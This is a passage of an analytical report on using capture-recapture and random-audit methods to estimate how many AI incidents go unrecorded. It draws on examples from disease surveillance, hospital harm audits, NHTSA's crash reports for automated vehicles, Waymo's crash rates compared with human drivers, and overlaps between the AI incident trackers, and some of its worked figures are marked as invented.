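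A third list can narrow the range. Suppose the odds ratio θ is between 1 and 3 for every pair of the invented lists A, B and C. The total is then 1,885 to 4,415 based on A and B, 2,028 to 4,884 based on A and C, and 1,508 to 3,524 based on B and C. It must fall within all three ranges, so it is between 2,028 and 3,524. The log-linear estimate of 6,800 would require odds ratios of 4.3 to 6.3 for all three pairs, and it is easier to judge whether those are plausible than to judge a claim about a three-way term.

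*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* makes a narrower assumption, which concerns only how some of the lists depend on each other among incidents that the other lists missed. For incidents not on C, the counts from A and B give an estimate of 1,500 × θ unseen incidents. If θ is between 1 and 3 for these incidents, the total is between 2,300 and 5,300.

### Adding chance errors to the range

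These ranges treat the counts as exact. A dependence-robust confidence interval also allows for chance variation in them. For each possible total, the analyst tests whether the observed counts could plausibly have come from a population of that size with an odds ratio inside the chosen limits. The interval contains every total that passes. A simpler method is to apply the logit interval at each end of the range, which gives about 1,080 to 5,750 for lists A and B.

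*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to people who inject drugs in Brussels. A fieldwork survey, two treatment centres and a crisis shelter had together recorded 306 people. Standard log-linear models gave totals from 370 to 880. The two-list formula for the survey and the shelter gave 272, fewer than the 306 already recorded, so those two sources were probably positively dependent.

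| Limits on the odds ratio for every pair | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 429 to 561 |
| 1 to 5 | 434 to 784 |
| 1 to 10 | 436 to 1,310 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 306 to 1,311 |

The first interval is narrow because the counts conflict with the assumed limits on θ. Ignoring chance error, the counts for the survey and the shelter imply at most 409 people if θ is no more than 3, while the counts for the survey and the treatment centres imply at least 553 if θ is at least 1. No total satisfies both conditions, and the interval exists only because chance error might explain the gap. The conflict disappears once the upper limit on θ reaches about 5.1, so a range of 1 to 10 is safer here. Anyone using this method should check that the ranges from different pairs overlap before reporting a narrow interval.

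Limiting the three-way term worked less well. Sun and colleagues allowed the odds ratio between two lists to differ by only about 10% between people on the third list and people not on it. One method gave an interval of 493 to 2,057, and another gave no upper limit.

In simulations, choosing the best-fitting log-linear model produced 95% intervals that contained the true total at most about 80% of the time. The dependence-robust intervals reached 95% coverage when the true dependence was within the limits, but they do not guarantee this coverage when it is outside those limits.

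### Giving some values more weight

A Bayesian analyst also says which values within the range are more likely. Suppose the prior for θ is centred on 2, with a 95% chance that θ is between 1 and 4. Combining this with the chance error in lists A and B gives a central estimate of 3,150 incidents and a 95% interval of roughly 1,810 to 6,010. Without the chance error, the interval would still run from 1,885 to 5,680, because most of the uncertainty comes from the prior.

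A prior is useful when someone needs an average, for example to set an insurance premium. But a reader who disagrees with the prior can't easily work out what the result would be under a different one. For a public estimate of AI incidents, it seems better to give the range first and the Bayesian result second.

### Justifying the limits

The best evidence about dependence is how records reach each list. In Brussels, some of the fieldwork survey's first participants came through treatment centres and then recruited people they knew. This was a good reason to expect positive dependence. Editors of AI incident databases could supply similar evidence by recording what prompted each entry.

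Evidence from similar lists can also help. Lum and Ball, for example, borrowed odds ratios from other countries' lists of wartime killings, but such lists are a poor guide to lists of chatbot harms.

A third list gives more direct evidence of dependence between the other two. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* describes estimating odds ratios between surveillance systems before calculating a total. In the invented data, among the incidents in C, the odds ratio between A and B is 4, so an upper limit of 3 looks too low. Raising the limit to 5 for all three pairs widens the range from 2,028–3,524 to 2,028–5,540.

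An analyst can instead set limits on the probability that Zhang and colleagues use. With two lists this is ψ, the chance that B catches an incident that A missed:

**total = incidents on A + incidents only on B / ψ**

Independence implies that ψ is 60/390, or 15.4%, and the total is 1,885. If B catches only 10% of the incidents that A missed, the total is 390 + 230/0.10 = 2,690, and if it catches 5%, the total is 4,990. The people who run B may have some idea which of these is realistic. The analyst should publish the limits on ψ and the reasons for them before calculating the total, because knowing the total could tempt the analyst to adjust them.

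### When a wide range is enough

A range of 1,253 to 4,415 incidents is enough to answer some questions. List A covers between 9% and 31% of incidents, so it is far from complete. A regulator that has decided to act when a product causes more than 1,000 incidents a year can act. But if people doing the same work without AI would have caused 2,500 incidents, we can't tell from the range whether the AI is safer.

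The change in incidents between years can be clearer than the total in either year. Suppose the next year's lists have 300 and 220 incidents, with 50 in common. The range for that year is 895 to 3,020, which overlaps heavily with the previous year's. But if the odds ratio was the same in both years and lay between 0.5 and 3, incidents fell by between 29% and 32%. Chance error makes this estimate less certain, and a change in how one list copies from the other would invalidate it.

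### Making one list random

Suppose a regulator has a register of 100,000 AI deployments and examines a random tenth of them. Its reviewers find 300 incidents, of which 39 are also on list A. List A therefore covers an estimated 13% of incidents. It has 390 entries, so the estimated total is 390 / 0.13 = 3,000.

The audit gives every incident the same one-in-ten chance of selection, whether it is a fatal crash or a minor billing error. It doesn't matter how biased List A is, because its editors' choices don't affect which incidents the audit selects.

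The regulator knows it examined exactly a tenth of deployments. The overlap formula wastes that information, but two other calculations use it.

| Method | Calculation | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with A | 390 × 300 / 39 | 3,000 | 2,170 to 3,830 |
| Audit alone | 300 / 0.1 | 3,000 | 2,680 to 3,320 |
| Audit plus A | 390 + 261 / 0.1 | 3,000 | 2,700 to 3,300 |

The last method counts A's 390 incidents as known and scales up only the 261 that the audit found and A missed. It uses the same formula with ψ, but ψ is now the sampling rate, which the regulator chose. A adds little precision here because it covers only 13% of incidents. If it covered half, the standard error would fall from about 164 with the audit alone to about 116.

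The intervals assume that each deployment has at most one incident. If a single popular chatbot causes a third of all incidents, the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes that chatbot. The regulator could instead examine a sample of conversations or decisions from every very large deployment, and take a random sample of the smaller deployments.

### Anchor streams in disease surveillance

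Epidemiologists call a random sample used in this way an anchor stream. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community that offers voluntary tests on Monday mornings. People with symptoms are more likely to come, so the results are weak evidence of how common the disease is. After voluntary testing closes, staff test a random sample of residents.

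The design has four conditions:

- Staff tell people that they are in the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that selection cannot change who volunteers.
- Staff can link the results of both kinds of test to individuals.
- Very few people refuse or are impossible to reach.
- The test makes no mistakes, though later work relaxes this condition.

Timing matters for AI audits too, because a company that knows an audit is coming may start reporting incidents to list A or clean up its records. The regulator should therefore announce which deployments it will examine only after closing list A for the period.

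An incident database lists harms but not the deployments that someone checked and found safe. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* deals with such lists and shows how ordinary formulas overstate the uncertainty when the population is fixed. For example, a regulator who has examined half of the deployments has to estimate only what happened in the other half.

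*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to lists with false entries, using data on 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported that the cancer returned in 83 of them. Reviewers examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 true recurrences, 14 of which the hospitals had reported. Three other hospital reports in the sample were wrong, so about 82% of the sampled reports were correct.

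The corrected estimate was 156 recurrences, with a 95% interval of 119 to 199. The ordinary two-list formula, which ignored the false reports, gave 178. The random sample alone gave about 160, with a slightly wider interval of 113 to 206.

The same paper shows that an analyst can merge several biased lists into one before comparing it with the random sample, no matter how strongly the lists depend on each other. AIID, AIAAIC and AIM could therefore be merged into a single list, even though they draw on the same news. An audit would also show what share of the merged entries were real.

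### When the reviewers make mistakes

Suppose 3,000 incidents happened and the audited tenth contains 300, but the reviewers find only 240. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 2,400. If the analyst knows that reviewers find 80% of incidents, dividing that estimate by 0.8 gives the correct total of 3,000.

The overlap formula has the advantage here of not requiring the detection rate. If the reviewers have not seen list A, they should find about 31 of the 39 incidents that A recorded in the audited deployments. The formula then gives 390 × 240 / 31, or about 3,020. This works only if reviewers are as likely to find A's incidents as others. They are probably more likely to find the dramatic incidents that reach the news, which would make the estimate too low.

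False alarms need a different correction. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, use a standard formula for imperfect medical tests:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that reviewers flag, and specificity is the share of harmless deployments that they clear. If reviewers flag 3% of deployments with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the estimated total is about 3,630 incidents. At 99% specificity, the estimate falls to about 2,530 because almost a hundred of the 300 flags would be false. At 97%, it is zero because false alarms alone could explain every flag.

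Manufacturers publish these error rates for medical tests, but auditors of AI deployments would have to measure their own. A second team could re-examine every deployment the first team flagged and a random sample of those it cleared.

### How large the sample has to be

The variance formula in Lyles and colleagues can be rearranged to give the share of deployments to examine. If U is the expected number of incidents missing from list A, and SE is the standard error that the analyst is willing to accept:

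**share to examine = U / (U + SE²)**

This table assumes 100,000 deployments, a list that covers 13% of incidents and an acceptable standard error of 10% of the total.

| True incidents | Deployments to examine |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 2,800 |
| 300 | about 22,500 |
| 30 | about 74,000 |

As a rough rule, reviewers need to find around 100 incidents to get a standard error of 10% of the estimated rate. If harm occurs in one conversation in a million, they would have to read about 100 million conversations. Finding no harm in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers find none in 10,000 random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 incidents in 100 million conversations.

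Software can reduce the reviewers' work by flagging suspicious records, but they still need to read a random sample of the rest. Suppose software flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find 80 incidents among them. They then read a random 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find one incident. Because they read one in 99 of the unflagged conversations, that incident counts as 99, more than half of the estimated total of 179. The estimate would have been 80 if they had found none, or 278 if they had found two.

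### A precedent in American hospitals

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has used random audits to test hospitals' own incident lists. For its report *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, nurses screened the records of 770 randomly selected patients discharged in October 2018, looking for clues such as a recorded fall. All were insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Doctors then reviewed the flagged records and those of every patient readmitted within 30 days. They found that 25% of the sampled patients had suffered harm, with 12% of the sample suffering serious events such as a longer stay, permanent injury or death.

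Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 harm events the audit had found. They had missed 49% of those 266, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Manski's approach suits this case, and it puts the share of the 266 events that hospitals captured between 35% and 51%. Counting the 33 unanswered events as unknown widens the range to between 31% and 57%.

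An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found even lower coverage. It estimated that incident reports covered 14% of harm to Medicare patients, almost the same as list A's invented 13%. Staff did not regard 61% of the events as reportable. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but didn't this time. The two audits don't show how much reporting improved, because the later one also counted other surveillance systems.

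HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 events that hospitals had captured were subject to mandatory outside reporting, but hospitals had reported only five of those. Fifteen is a small number, but the result is a reason not to assume that a regulator's file of AI incidents is complete, even when reporting is mandatory.

### What an AI audit would need

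A random sample requires a complete register to draw from. A company that runs a chatbot has records of its conversations, and a benefits agency has a file for each decision. Nobody has a register of open models that people download and run privately, so an audit could not cover them.

The records must also show what happened afterwards. A patient's file often shows both the treatment and the injury, but a chat log may show that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and not whether the user followed it. Reviewers might have to contact a sample of users, some of whom would not reply. For loan or benefit decisions, they could re-examine each case to check whether the decision was wrong.

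Privacy makes this harder, because matching an audited incident with list A may require names, dates and places. Reviewers could do the matching inside the company's secure systems and release only the totals. Removing personal details before the review would protect users better but hide many matches.

The audit and list A need to use the same definition of harm, as any two lists do. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to hospitals' narrow definitions and recommends a shared classification.

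Participation has to be almost complete. Suppose the owners of 500 of the 10,000 selected deployments refuse access, and reviewers find 300 incidents in the other 9,500. The estimated total would be 3,000 if none of the 500 had an incident and 8,000 if they all did. A refusal rate of only 5% leaves a wide range, and companies with incidents to hide have the most reason to refuse.

A public inspector with the legal power to demand records is best suited to run an audit across companies. An independent research group could audit a company that volunteers, but the results would apply only to that company. Companies could also audit themselves at lower cost, if outsiders draw the sample and check some of the reviews.

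### Audit or another list?

If each review takes two hours, reviewing 10,000 deployments takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. Building a new list from lawsuits or consumer complaints would probably take far less work. But adding list C to A and B produced estimates ranging from 1,933 to 6,800, depending on the model.

A small audit may be the better choice. Examining 1,000 deployments would take a little over one person-year and find about 30 incidents. Combined with list A, the results would give a 95% interval of roughly 2,000 to 4,000. That is no wider than many of the ranges above, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the odds ratio.

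For very rare harms, such as deaths, a new list is usually more useful than a random audit. A random sample of any affordable size would probably contain none, while coroners' or court records might identify dozens. A new list also gives investigators more individual cases to learn from. Random audits work best for fairly common harms that leave evidence in an organisation's records, such as wrongful refusals of benefits or errors in medical notes.

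## Crashes of automated vehicles

The Standing General Order (SGO) produces a public file of incidents that companies must report by law. Analysts have no such file for most other AI harms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued the order in 2021 and last amended it in 2025. The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

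The order treats two kinds of technology differently. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving within set limits. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. In both cases, the company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. These are the thresholds in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025:

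| Deadline | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

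A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a lawsuit, customer complaint or news report, even if nobody has checked it. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. Before that, companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA mainly wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle bumped a stationary automated one. Such cases were common. Teoh and colleagues analysed 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The automated vehicle had stopped in 429 of them, and they judged 368 of those 429 too minor for a person to report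 to the police. Many similar crashes would now be exempt, although a broken sensor can easily cost more than $1,000.

The legal duty to report crashes changed in mid-June 2025, so coverage cannot be assumed constant, and a trend across that year is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues calculated that reported crashes fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. If the new rule removed half of the reports from mid-June onward, and 60% of the year's miles came after that date, the rule alone would have lowered the figure from 9.4 to about 6.6, even if the vehicles were no safer.

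In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the current rules for now. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Filings are not crashes

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled every automated-driving report up to August 2026 and reduced them to separate crashes:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All company filings | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system confirmed as on | 3,253 |
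| On a public road | 3,031 |
| One record per crash | 2,668 |
| After excluding cases whose descriptions showed they did not qualify | 2,450 |

About two-thirds of the 2,450 crashes happened in 2025 or 2026. NHTSA expects to receive many more reports of automated-driving crashes over the next three years, about 5,425 a year. It also expects about 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, which it says is consistent with the number it has been receiving.

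Some duplicates are updates to an earlier report, and others come from two companies reporting the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed reports on crashes that its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise had also reported. Teoh and colleagues therefore reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns*, removed duplicates by report number, which would not catch a second company's report of the same crash. NHTSA provides a separate incident number to link such reports. Teoh and colleagues criticise it for working at the level of the company instead of the crash, but Jang found that it linked 149 groups of Cruise and GM reports and missed only five pairs in the whole file.

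Matching these records to another list is harder. According to NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files give the month of a crash but not the day, and omit the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were missing details, and some were blank. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in these redacted records. The crashes were already in NHTSA's data, but the public could not easily tell which ones they were.

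Even an unredacted description can leave out important facts. Jang found 112 crashes in which the company had recorded an airbag deployment elsewhere on the form, but at least 20 of the descriptions omitted it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), an insurer-funded research body, has asked NHTSA to stop companies from withholding whole descriptions and to create one main record per crash.

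### Crashes that companies miss or misreport

Automated vehicles usually have many sensors and send data back to their operators, so a company is unlikely to miss a serious crash. But most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. If a car can't transmit crash data, its manufacturer may learn of a crash only when the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

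In its first release of SGO data, NHTSA named data sent automatically by vehicles as the most common source of reports. For driver-assistance systems, consumer complaints came second. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data will therefore tend to report more crashes, even if its system is no more dangerous. Tesla filed the most reports in the data that Palit and colleagues studied, but this does not show that its system was the most dangerous. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using compliance data to rank systems in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

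Companies can also misreport crashes they know about. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A simple count would have included the crash because Cruise did report it, but the omission would matter more in separate estimates of severe and minor crashes.

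In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months after the crashes, when the rules then allowed only a few days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. If the late reports were a random selection, matching the SGO with another list before they arrived would have given about the same estimate of total crashes, but would have underestimated the SGO's eventual coverage.

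NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news and consumer complaints. This should make the SGO data more complete, but it also makes a crash that appears in one of those sources more likely to appear in the SGO data.

### California's collision reports

California is the obvious source of a second list. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. Companies must file the report on a standard form within ten days, according to *AVOID* (2023), which describes a dataset of such crashes.

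But the same company files both reports, probably from the same internal records. Suppose a company has 500 crashes and leaves 100 of them out of both files. Clerical errors then remove a random 5% of the other 400 from each file, so each has 380 crashes and they share 361. The two-list formula gives 380 × 380 / 361 = 400. This estimate corrects for the clerical errors but still excludes the 100 crashes that the company left out. Without clerical errors, the files would match perfectly, and the analyst might conclude that both were complete.

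The two lists also have different reporting rules. California requires a report for damage of any amount, so a crash since June 2025 that appears only in the DMV file may have been too minor for the SGO. Lin and colleagues add that California has had different reporting requirements for vehicles in testing and vehicles in commercial service. An analyst would have to restrict both files to crashes that both sets of rules cover. The comparison could then reveal a crash that a company reported to the DMV and forgot to report under the SGO, but not a crash it reported to neither.

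### News reports against DMV reports

News is a more independent source, since a journalist can hear about a crash from a witness. But AIID's monthly counts barely follow California's collisions. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.123 over 85 months, though the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover 74 months.

They also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", by the level and trend of incidents. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a Cohen's kappa of only 0.062. A change-detection method found five sudden changes in the DMV series and three in AIID's, of which two coincided.

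The low agreement on phases results partly from how the method treats months without incidents. AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and the method classified these as "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV data included collisions throughout, so none of their months received that label. The sources could therefore agree in at most 39 months, and they agreed in 13.

Abraham and colleagues treat the DMV reports as the closest available approximation to the truth. Their results are good evidence that AIID cannot be used to track the number of collisions in California. But neither the correlation nor kappa measures overlap. Even if every Californian crash in AIID were also in the DMV file, the monthly counts could be uncorrelated because journalists cover so few of the crashes reported to the DMV.

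Estimating a total would require looking up each of AIID's Californian crashes in the DMV file. Any crash that met California's criteria but was missing from the file would be direct evidence of an omission, which a comparison between two company-filed lists cannot provide. The estimate would still probably be too low, because severe crashes are more likely to reach both the news and the regulator. AIID also has so few automated-vehicle incidents that the overlap would be small.

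*AVOID* supplements official crash reports with news and social media posts, so an analyst would have to separate the sources before using it to estimate crash rates.

### Which pair comes closest to independence

Insurance claims are of limited use as another source, even though the other driver in a crash has a financial reason to file one. A claim against the company counts as notice under the SGO, so it should prompt a report, and insurers do not publish claims in a form that can be matched with SGO reports. A company's published safety data are no better than the DMV file, since they come from the same company and often from the same SGO reports.

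For crashes that cause injury or serious damage, police records come closest to being independent of company reports, because the other driver, a passer-by or an officer can start one without the company's involvement. Some dependence remains because police may contact the company and NHTSA checks police records for missing reports. The SGO form records how the company first heard of the crash, including whether it was from law enforcement. An analyst could remove crashes reported to the company by law enforcement from the SGO data before calculating the estimate, but this would not remove crashes that the company reported only after NHTSA asked about them.

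Police miss many crashes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research in which about two-thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and a French study in which police had recorded only 37.7% of 59,714 casualties. Police reporting in New Zealand varied with the severity of the injury, which is a more serious problem because low coverage would not by itself bias the estimate. If serious crashes are also more likely to reach the SGO, the two sources will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Separate estimates for crashes with and without an airbag deployment would reduce this error.

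No public study has matched the two lists, so no total is available, but part of the calculation is already possible. Teoh and colleagues checked whether each SGO record mentioned police involvement, such as an officer's investigation or information from a police report. They found a mention in 16% of the 577 crashes they thought too minor to report to the police, 42% of the 79 they classed as "maybe" and 68% of the 80 that seemed clearly reportable, or about 180 of the 736 crashes overall.

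These 180 are not an overlap between two lists, because all the information comes from the SGO. If each of them did have a police record, though, the estimated total would be:

**total = 736 × (police records of automated-vehicle crashes) / 180**

The estimate still needs a count of police records that involve a vehicle that was driving itself. If a search of state police files found 200 (an invented figure), the estimated total would be about 818 crashes, and the SGO's coverage would be 90%. Finding the real count would require police forms that reliably show whether automation was on.

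This would be even more useful for driver assistance, where the SGO's coverage is much less certain. It would also be harder, since an officer may have to rely on the driver to say whether the system was on, and drivers could have legal reasons to blame it or not mention it.

### From crashes to crashes per mile

NHTSA does not collect mileage. IIHS and others asked it to, but NHTSA replied that the SGO is an early-warning system for defects and is not meant for comparing companies. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

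Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for these comparisons. Its total reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Teoh and colleagues had 141 Cruise crashes in their sample but could not calculate the company's crash rate without comparable mileage.

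A crash rate must use crashes and miles from the same type of operation. Waymo had 488 crashes in the same sample, 372 of them without a human driver in the car. Its published mileage, about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, covers only driverless operation, so the correct rate is 372 / 50, or about 7.4 reported crashes per million miles. Using all 488 crashes would overstate the rate at 9.8.

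Filtering crash records by operator type can also mislead, because companies report driverless cars differently. Waymo reports no operator, while Cruise reported a remote one. Jang found that selecting only crashes with no operator left 456 from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's, so results for this group describe Waymo rather than driverless cars in general.

Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents in AIID by California's official mileage. The number of incidents stayed almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They conclude that growth in mileage, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and AIID's coverage may have changed over the period.

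### Human crashes that never reach the police

Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 7.4, but that includes many bumps and scrapes that a human driver would never report. There are two main ways to make the figures comparable.

The first adjustment is to increase the human crash rate. If police miss half of all crashes, the true rate is 4.06 / 0.5, or about 8.1. Estimates of the missing share vary. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* put it at about 30% in 2010, while a similar survey in 1981 found 47%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses about half for all crashes and a third for those with injuries. Both surveys depend on what people remember and regard as a crash, so they can omit minor damage, such as a scratched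 bumper, that Waymo had to report.

Teoh and colleagues instead reduced Waymo's figure. They read every crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three readers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They classed 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as reportable and 39 as "maybe", and counted all 64.

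The next table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The first three rows and the last row use figures in ways that their original sources did not.

| Waymo crashes | Human crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | Police-reported | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| All 372 | Adjusted for 30% unreported | 7.4 | 5.8 | 28% higher |
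| All 372 | Adjusted for 50% unreported | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8% lower |
| 64 reportable or "maybe" | Police-reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 25 clearly reportable | Police-reported | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |

The published result, a crash rate 68% lower than the human rate, therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to exclude 308 crashes. Still, only a very large error would reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes in 50 million miles, so the two rates would be equal if 55% of its 372 crashes were reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues estimated that 17% were.

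Two checks suggest that 17% may be somewhat low, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the crash descriptions. On a sample chosen to resemble Teoh and colleagues', the model judged 26.8% of all companies' crashes to be reportable, compared with the 21.6% that Teoh and colleagues found. If Waymo's count of reportable crashes rose in proportion, it would be about 79, and Waymo's rate would be 61% below the human rate.

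The other check uses the 180 crashes with police involvement. Teoh and colleagues believe these support their approach, because police were rarely involved in the crashes they excluded and not always involved in those they kept. They conclude that the true level of reporting may be lower than they assumed. But they excluded so many crashes that the 180 with police involvement outnumber the 159 they judged reportable across all companies. Scaling Waymo's rate by the ratio of 180 to 159 would make it about 64% lower than the human rate. Police may also attend a minor crash because a robotaxi is blocking the road, so the 180 could overstate how many crashes would lead to an ordinary police report.

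It would be wrong to make both adjustments at once, because Waymo's figure would then exclude minor crashes while the human figure included them. Comparing Waymo's 1.28 with a human rate of 8.1 would misleadingly suggest an 84% reduction.

### Injuries, claims and deaths

A comparison of injury crashes depends less on these judgements, because people are more likely to report crashes that cause injuries. Waymo had 14 known injury crashes among the 64, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. Teoh and colleagues excluded another 34 crashes with minor or moderate injuries, across all companies, because they seemed too slight to report. Even if all 34 had involved driverless Waymos, Waymo's rate would be 0.96, still 36% below the human rate. Police miss about a third of human injury crashes, so the real difference would be larger.

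Injury crashes also help explain why Waymo's advantage seems to vary so much between cities:

| City | All reportable crashes: Waymo / human | Waymo's rate is lower by | Injury crashes: Waymo / human | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 | 76% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 | 71% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 | 35% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |

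Human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco had injury crashes at nearly the same rate, but the police in San Francisco recorded only about half as many crashes overall. One likely reason is that people there report fewer minor crashes to the police. Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage, while California's was $1,000. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage over human drivers looks small across all crashes but about the same as elsewhere for injury crashes alone. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Waymo had just seven injury crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

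Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. The public still benefits from these avoided injuries, but they are not evidence that the cars drive better.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. These reductions are larger than those Teoh and colleagues found, but they cover only liability claims. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo would usually be liable, so the crash would not count against Waymo. The reductions are therefore better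 evidence that Waymo causes fewer crashes than that it is involved in fewer.

Deaths are the least likely to go unreported, but they are rare. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, which would happen by chance about a third of the time even if it were no safer. At the same human rate, the expected number over 200 million miles is 4.4, enough for a count of fatal crashes to start being informative.

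## Harm from chatbots, agents and other general-purpose AI

The comparison of Waymo with human drivers relied on a legal duty to report crashes and on published mileage. Analysts of chatbots and AI agents lack equally good data on incidents or usage. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on the method but estimate harm from usage figures.

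### The missing overlap between the trackers

A three-list estimate from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM needs seven counts, one for each combination of trackers. *Whose Risks Count?* gives only one, the 6,129 incidents found only in AIM. The other six add up to 2,872, but the paper doesn't break that total down. Here are two invented breakdowns that both fit the published totals.

| | Division 1 | Division 2 |
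|---|---|---|
| AIID only | 600 | 300 |
| AIAAIC only | 900 | 800 |
| AIM only | 6,129 | 6,129 |
| AIID and AIAAIC | 200 | 700 |
| AIID and AIM | 500 | 500 |
| AIAAIC and AIM | 400 | 500 |
| All three | 272 | 72 |
| Two-list estimate (AIM against the other two combined) | 17,900 | 19,300 |
| Three-list estimate (all pairs dependent) | 31,500 | 9,600 |

The two-list estimates differ by 8%, but one three-list estimate is more than three times the other. Anyone with the grouped records could find the real counts by checking which trackers recorded each incident. The identifier alone doesn't show this, because a merged incident keeps the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record whether or not AIM also recorded the incident.

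Even the real counts would not give a reliable total, because the trackers draw on much of the same news coverage and the researchers screened only AIM's records for actual harm.

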